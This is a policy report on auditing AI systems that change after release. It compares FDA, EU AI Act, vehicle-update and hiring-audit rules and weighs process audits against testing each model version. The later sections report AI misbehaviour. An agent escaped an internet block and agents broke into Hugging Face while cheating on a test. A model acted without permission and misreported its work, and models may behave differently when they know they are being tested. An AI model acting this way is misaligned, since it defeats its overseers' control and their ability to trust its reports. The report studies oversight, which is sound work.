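The EU AI Act contains a similar idea in much less detail. Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must put it through a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, and a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to Recital 128, the provider should treat the system as new if a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance, or if its intended purpose changes.

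Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

A recruitment system might adjust its rankings every month as employers record whom they hired. The provider doesn't need a new assessment each month if it described those adjustments and their limits at the start. It probably does need one if it replaces the model with a different kind or begins to sell the system for deciding who gets a loan.

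The exception covers systems that "continue to learn", which means adapting automatically, according to the recital. It therefore fits the recruitment system better than a model that a company retrains in-house and releases as a new version every quarter. But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment, so that company may also be able to argue that its planned retraining is not a substantial modification.

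A change plan under the EU AI Act gets less outside scrutiny than one submitted to the FDA. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics and regulated products, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The technical documentation has to explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes, but Article 43 sets no acceptance limits and doesn't require the provider to compare each version with the original. A provider could copy the FDA's approach, but it could also write a vague plan and approve it.

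Nobody knows yet how this will work, because the high-risk duties have not begun. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

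### Certifying the process that updates a car

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) comes closest to approving an update process. It concerns type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model and the maker can then sell every car of that model. To get approval, a maker needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for assessing, testing, recording and delivering updates.

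The Dutch approval authority, RDW, explains in *Software updates* that it issues this certificate after an audit by RDW or a technical service it has designated. The certificate lasts for at most three years.

To get a car approved, the maker must supply both a certificate and a representative vehicle for tests, according to the copy of the regulation in Glama's *UN R156*. The authority therefore starts with evidence about both the process and a product.

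After that, the maker has to assess whether each update affects an existing approval. An identification number called an RXSWIN helps it keep track. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the number identifies the software configuration relevant to one type approval, and the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions it covers. Averill's auditor recorded the program name and compilation date for much the same reason.

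If a vehicle maker changes how hard the brakes respond, it has to go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests. It doesn't have to go back for a change like moving a button on the radio screen. It still has to document the purpose of that update and confirm that the update passed the maker's own tests, but no outsider needs to look at the new version before drivers get it.

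The hard cases are updates that seem minor but affect a safety system. An engineer might change the software to shut down a camera sooner to save the battery, without knowing that the emergency braking system uses the same camera. If the maker records this as an energy update with no effect on any approval, the authority may never examine it. The certificate is evidence that the maker checks whether each update affects an approval, but the maker can still reach the wrong conclusion about a particular update.

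No public study seems to have measured how often makers misclassify updates. An authority could find out by sampling updates that makers had classed as irrelevant to their products' approval and having its own engineers classify them again. The rules are also still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a UN working group's discussions in May 2026 on when approvals remain valid and how authorities issue the certificates.

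### Fewer tests for a similar model

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under its safety chapter, a developer assesses a model's systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and sends the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why those risks are acceptable.

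The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Training the model further, giving it new tools or learning of a serious incident could provide those grounds. If the developer makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

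A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the full process. It has to show three things for each risk:

1. The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error, on short benchmarks of relevant abilities.
3. The developer knows of no other difference between the models that could increase the risk.

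If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its model report either.

Short benchmarks are weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous. Suppose the reference model averages 50% on a 200-question test about cyberattacks and the new model averages 55%. If luck affects each answer independently, the new model will still score no higher than the reference about one time in six. A longer test or repeated runs of the same test would help.

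The comparison also covers only systemic risks, so a new model could count as similarly safe and still read Averill's invoices worse than the old one.

### Audits by the calendar

Some laws require audits on a fixed schedule rather than when the software changes. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Since 5 July 2023, employers using such software have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

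The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then compares the rates. If it selects 40% of men and 36% of women, the women's ratio is 36/40, or 0.90. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under an old rule of thumb in American employment law, anything below 0.80 is a warning sign.

Suppose an employer gets this result on 10 January, and in April the vendor releases a new version that selects only 28% of women, which lowers the ratio to 0.70. The law doesn't require a new audit after an update, so the employer would probably keep using the tool with a published ratio of 0.90 until the following January.

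Even the next audit might miss the change. If it pools a year of records in which the old version assessed three quarters of the candidates and the new version assessed the rest, it will show that the tool selected 34% of women, for a ratio of 0.85. An auditor could find the fall to 0.70 by separating the records by version, but would need to know when the vendor changed the tool.

The city has not enforced the law well. The city agency responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt report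 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations.

These findings cover whether employers follow the rules and whether the city notices when they don't, but not how often a tool changed between audits. They suggest that a yearly audit is of limited use if the regulator can't tell a proper audit from a poor one.

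Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to undergo independent audits as well as report on their models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits and the duty to have a framework for managing catastrophic risks begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

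Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor will assess whether the developer meets its obligations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws in California and New York, under which developers mostly assess themselves and disclose the results.

Besides the yearly audit, the bill requires a developer to publish a report before it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the developer writes that report itself, and if it releases models evenly through the year, each will be in use for about six months on average before the next audit begins. A new filter or an edit to the system instructions may not count as a substantial modification, so the developer might not have to report it.

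### Who tests the changed version?

| Rule | Examined at the start | Examined for each change | What forces a new approval or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The FDA reviews the device and the plan | The maker tests the new version against limits in the plan | A significant change outside the plan, or one that didn't follow its protocol |
| EU AI Act, planned changes | The provider, or sometimes an outside body, assesses the system and the planned changes | Whatever the provider's documentation promises | An unplanned change that may affect compliance, or a new purpose |
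| UN Regulation No. 156 | The authority audits the update process and has a vehicle tested | The maker judges the effect on approvals and runs its own tests | An update that affects a type approval |
| EU code of practice | The developer fully assesses a reference model | The developer runs short benchmarks if the new model is similar | Grounds to believe that the risks are no longer acceptable |
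| New York City | An independent auditor compares the tool's selection rates | Nothing | A year since the last audit |
| Illinois, from 2028 | No approval | The developer reports on new or substantially modified models | A year since the last audit of the developer |

Evidence about a process is not enough on its own under any of these rules. The FDA combines the process with acceptance tests on every changed version. Car makers need a certified process, but they also test each update. Illinois adds a report on each new model to its yearly audit. Under New York City's law, by contrast, the auditor examines the tool's results but not how the vendor changes it.

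Under the EU AI Act's exception for planned changes, a provider could assess its own plan, let the system adapt for years, and never have to show an outsider a test of the current version. The provider would still be responsible if the system stopped meeting the Act's requirements, but someone would have to notice the failure before the provider could be held to account.

In most cases, the maker tests its own changes, and outsiders examine the plan or the process. This can work well if an outsider sets the pass mark beforehand, as the FDA does. It is much weaker if the maker can choose the tests after seeing the new version, because the maker can leave out any test that version would fail.

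There is little evidence on whether these rules keep changed products safe. Medical devices may be the best place to look, because researchers could compare the errors and injuries that followed changes made under a plan with those that followed similar changes made through a new submission. Only 28 of the devices authorized in 2024 had plans, so researchers may have to wait some years for enough cases.

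## Whether auditing the update process can replace auditing each AI model

Suppose the provider of Averill's invoice reader makes 50 changes a year to its weights, instructions, filters and serving software. An outside auditor could examine how the provider makes those changes, test every changed version, or use evidence about the process to choose which versions to test and how thoroughly.

### Three positions

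One argument for auditing only the update process is that a model can change faster than auditors can audit it. If the provider changes something every week, a two-month audit describes a version that customers no longer use. The provider's process for testing and approving changes stays in place longer, and auditing it gives some evidence about every change in the year. Nobody seems to defend this position in full for AI, so the argument here is a reconstruction from what financial auditors do.

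The argument for auditing every version is that conclusions about one version can't be carried over to the next. After further training, any of the model's answers may have changed, and nobody can tell which by reading the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team became METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, took a similar view of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's statement that reliably judging the model's risky abilities would require ARC to experiment on the final deployed version and fine-tune the model itself. ARC was writing about one new model, and extending its view to every edit of a model's instructions is another inference made in this report.

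An auditor could also use evidence about the update process to decide when to audit a version and how deeply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It recommends that auditors examine the company as well as its systems, and return when something important changes. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Defense Department, calls periodic or event-driven revalidation essential. The idea that a developer with better change controls should face lighter audits comes from accounting.

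### The five premises, applied to a model

| Premise behind benchmarking | Does it hold for a model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked at the baseline | In part | Tests cover a sample of requests and may say little about others |
| Software does the same thing until something changes it | In part | Fixed weights don't change, but answers can vary from run to run |
| The auditor knows about every change | Yes, inside a developer with complete records | The auditor can compare the records with the live system |
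| None of the changes altered the control | No for new weights, in part for other changes | Training can affect any answer |
| Data, parameters and operations remain sound | In part | Users, documents and connected tools keep changing |

Averill's auditor needed only a few invoices to test the invoice check, because one simple rule covers every amount. A model has no such rule for the auditor to inspect. It may read one $10,501 invoice correctly and misread the next because the layout is different. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative outside the settings tested.

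Many AI services choose each next word partly at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers about the same invoice on different days. The auditor can carry forward an error rate, such as 3% of invoices, but not a particular answer.

Controls that require complete change records and restricted access transfer well to AI models. The auditor can compare the fingerprint of the weights on every server with that of the approved file. For instructions, filters and routing, the auditor can check that each live setting has a matching approval. To test access, the auditor can use an ordinary engineer's account to try to load different weights. An audit like this could have found the gap that let someone edit Grok's instructions without review.

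The developer may also have models it hasn't told the auditor about. Brundage and colleagues suggest looking for significant models that no auditor has assessed by tracking how a company uses its computing power, which they call compute accounting. They consider this technically hard to do well. It is the same test as matching Averill's tickets to its release log.

The comparison with accounting fails at the premise that a change left the tested property alone. Even with good change controls, Averill's auditor has to re-test any control that a change has altered. New weights may alter everything the auditor tested, so an auditor who follows the same rule has to test each new set of weights.

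The last premise can fail even if the developer changes nothing. Averill's suppliers might start sending phone photographs instead of scans, or someone might publish a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals.

### What would replace a test of the accounts?

Financial auditors also test the amounts directly, for instance against suppliers' copies, so they can find overpayments even if the invoice check has failed.

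METR's review of an Anthropic risk report from 2025 lists the kinds of public evidence the company used, including test results, the observed behavior of models already in use, and similarity to earlier models. Of these, observed behavior is most like an auditor's direct test of the accounts. The argument from similarity resembles benchmarking and has the same weakness when the weights have changed.

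Some claims are easy to test directly. Averill can have a clerk type in the totals from 200 invoices a month and compare them with the model's. A claim that a model doesn't deceive its users is harder to test, because there is no outside record of the right answer and someone has to read the conversations and judge them.

Reviewers would struggle to read enough conversations to rule out rare bad ones. If they find no bad conversations in a random sample of 3,000, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the overall rate is below about 0.1%. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 10,000 bad ones daily, and the reviewers may have missed some in the sample.

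Automated monitoring can cover far more. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. But monitors also need audits. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents found several new vulnerabilities.

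Incident data is the weakest substitute because it includes only what somebody noticed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, and even an agreed count would be hard to interpret because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't.

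Errors are also harder to correct in time than in accounting. Averill's auditor can find an error in January and have it corrected before the company publishes its accounts, but users have already received a model's real answers by the time anyone checks them.

### What a process audit can do

Process audits can address much of this if the developer's process requires a fixed set of tests on every version, with pass marks set in advance, as the FDA requires for medical devices changed under a plan. The auditor then checks that the developer ran the tests on the version it released and held back any version that failed. The auditor no longer has to assume that new weights behave like the old ones, because the developer tests them each time.

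OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests of a version can stop its release. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved the model's planned October launch after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes kept working without asking permission, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

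Jain said the new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task gets hard. But The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. An auditor who had carried forward the earlier model's results would therefore have been wrong about both evaluations.

This case supports testing every version, but it doesn't show that an outsider has to do the testing, since OpenAI found the problems itself and gave up a planned launch. It's also only one case, and it doesn't show how many faulty versions have passed. The news reports don't name the two evaluations or give their pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a rule or made a judgment after seeing the results.

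Outside audits of every release could also be too slow. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. If a developer released new weights every month and each release needed a four-month assessment, four such teams would have to work at once. That probably overstates the problem, because Apollo's questions are broader than those a release test would cover, and a second assessment should be quicker than the first.

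AI tools could speed up the work, but they also make mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher described these agents' results as often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

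A process audit is the right kind for some claims about the company, such as who can copy the weights, whether staff can report problems, and how closely the company watches its internal agents. Testing the released model's answers would not reveal these facts. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organization partly because a model can do harm without reaching customers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

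### Who chooses the tests?

The developer usually sets the tests for its own models, so it could pass a process audit by applying tests that are too easy. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own measures instead of just confirming the company's.

An outsider who examines the evidence may find it much weaker than the developer does. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that one piece of evidence, a survey about the use of the model, was of little help in judging the overall risk because of its sample size and how Anthropic worded the questions. An auditor who confirmed only that Anthropic carried out the survey and wrote the report would have missed these problems. OpenAI also lists reviews of its methods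 among the kinds of outside assessment it uses.

Fixed tests can also miss new behavior. In 2025, OpenAI tested a GPT-4o update that turned out to flatter users, but none of its release tests measured flattery. An auditor who checked whether the company had run its required tests would probably have found no exception.

A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test, whereas Averill's invoice check treats the auditor's invoice like any other. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's joint work with OpenAI as showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. A model could therefore pass every required test and still misbehave in use.

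The last two objections also apply to an outside auditor's tests, because the auditor could have failed to think of flattery and a model could recognize the tests. These objections are better arguments for watching real use than for auditing every version. Letting outsiders write some of the tests and keep them secret from the developer mainly addresses the first objection.

A process audit also assumes that good processes produce good models, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method that examines both the process and the model, because they regard each as an incomplete signal of quality. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid, and interviewed six experts. The method seemed usable and found problems, but the researchers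 did not test whether better processes cause better results.

### Schedules, certificates and triggers

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing things that change quickly more often than things that change slowly. Auditors would examine governance, security and the rules for approving releases once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would continuously check the settings and the model's behavior in use. Audit frequency would also depend on risk, so a slow-changing part of the company could still need frequent audits if a failure there would be serious.

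They also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. The certificate would define which changes are material, and a material change would suspend or downgrade it until someone had reviewed the new version. They acknowledge there is no consensus yet on which changes should count as material.

A threshold based on test scores is hard to set because scores also vary by chance. Suppose the certificate for Averill's invoice reader lapses if, after a change, it reads at least 10 fewer of 1,000 saved invoices correctly. If each change flips 40 answers by chance, with right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips equally likely, a harmless change has about an 8% chance of voiding the certificate. Fifty harmless changes a year would cause about four false alarms. A wider margin would cause fewer false alarms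 but miss more real declines.

Even slight fine-tuning can have broad effects, so it seems safer to treat any change to the weights as material and use score thresholds only for other changes.

Facchini also wants new audits to be triggered by changes to the model instead of a fixed interval, such as New York City's one year. Providers would have to announce these changes, and every response would identify the version that produced it. A notice period stated in documentation that the provider can edit would not count as evidence.

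For this to work, the version record has to identify the whole configuration, including the instructions, filters and serving software.

Facchini also proposes auditing classes of models, since the preference for founders from elite universities persisted across versions. A regulator could act on a finding about the class without waiting for a new audit of each version. But enforcing a numerical limit would still require testing the current model, because the size of the preference varied.

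Even when certain changes are supposed to trigger a review, the process still needs an audit, because a change that the provider doesn't record or wrongly calls routine won't trigger the review.

### Outside evaluators inside the developers

Averill's auditor can refuse to give an opinion if the company withholds evidence, but AI evaluators mostly depend on the developer's permission to get access. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

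Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

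Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

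OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will first study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Goodfire will analyze how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception.

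Transluce's work is the closest of these to an audit of the update process. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December, and their access is not comparable to an employee's. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model. At Averill, the equivalent would be checking what the change board did when a test failed.

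Many researchers think OpenAI's program falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

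The restriction on interviews matters for the same reason as the completeness of Averill's list of changes. If Averill chose which developers the auditor could meet, it could leave out the one who knew about the three unexplained releases.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If he is right, outsiders will examine some of OpenAI's models and tests, but none of them will yet audit whether its update process works as the company describes.

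### One developer's year

Suppose the provider of Averill's invoice reader claims that the model reads at least 94% of invoices correctly, that it refuses to help with cyberattacks, and that only 12 named employees can copy its weights. The table covers five of the provider's changes.

| Month | Change | What the auditor can carry forward | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | New base model | Tests of the company's access controls, if they cover the new file | A full outside audit with the auditor's own tests, which sets a new baseline |
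| April | Fine-tune on delivery charges | The same tests of access controls | All the fixed tests, some secret outside tests, and a comparison with January's model |
| June | Instruction to answer with the total only | The fingerprint shows that the weights are unchanged | Proof that the live text is the approved text, and a rerun of the fixed tests |
| August | Extra filter against requests for hacking help | January's and April's upper limits on dangerous answers, adjusted for June's results | Tests for harmless requests that the filter blocks |
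| October | New serving software | Most earlier results, if the answers match | The same requests sent through the old and new software |

In January, the model reads 950 of 1,000 saved invoices correctly. The April version reads 960, having fixed 25 old mistakes and made 15 new ones, 12 of them on invoices in euros. The new version passes the provider's rule that accuracy must not fall, so an auditor who checked only whether the provider obeyed its rule would find nothing wrong. Comparing the two lists of mistakes reveals the euro problem. The auditor also has to repeat the tests on cyberattacks, even though the training data contained only invoices.

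Reading June's instruction isn't enough to predict its effect, as Anthropic found when it limited the length of Claude's messages. But the provider can rerun its fixed tests in an afternoon, and an outside auditor needs to look more closely only if the results change by more than the certificate allows.

August's change is easier to reason about. If the provider keeps the old filter and adds a new one that can only block requests, the service can't let through anything it used to stop. The auditor then doesn't have to repeat every test on dangerous requests to show that the service is no more permissive than before. But the new filter might block a security firm's invoice for "penetration testing", so the provider has to test ordinary invoices. If the new filter replaces the old one, both kinds of test are necessary.

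In October, the provider can turn off the random choice of words and compare the answers from the old and new software. Small differences may remain because of how servers group requests, so it needs to set a tolerance first. One of Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected 0.8% of requests. To have a 95% chance of hitting a fault that common at least once, the provider has to send about 373 requests, spread across its servers as real traffic is. If the answers differ by more than the tolerance, it reruns the full tests.

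In December, the auditor compares the provider's change records with the live service's logs and finds an unrecorded change to the instructions that lasted three hours on 9 September. The text is in the logs, and the provider still has the weights, filters and serving software from that day, so the auditor can rebuild and test that version. Even if it turns out to be harmless, the auditor has less reason to trust the provider's account of the June, August and October versions, and should test them directly instead of relying on the provider's results.
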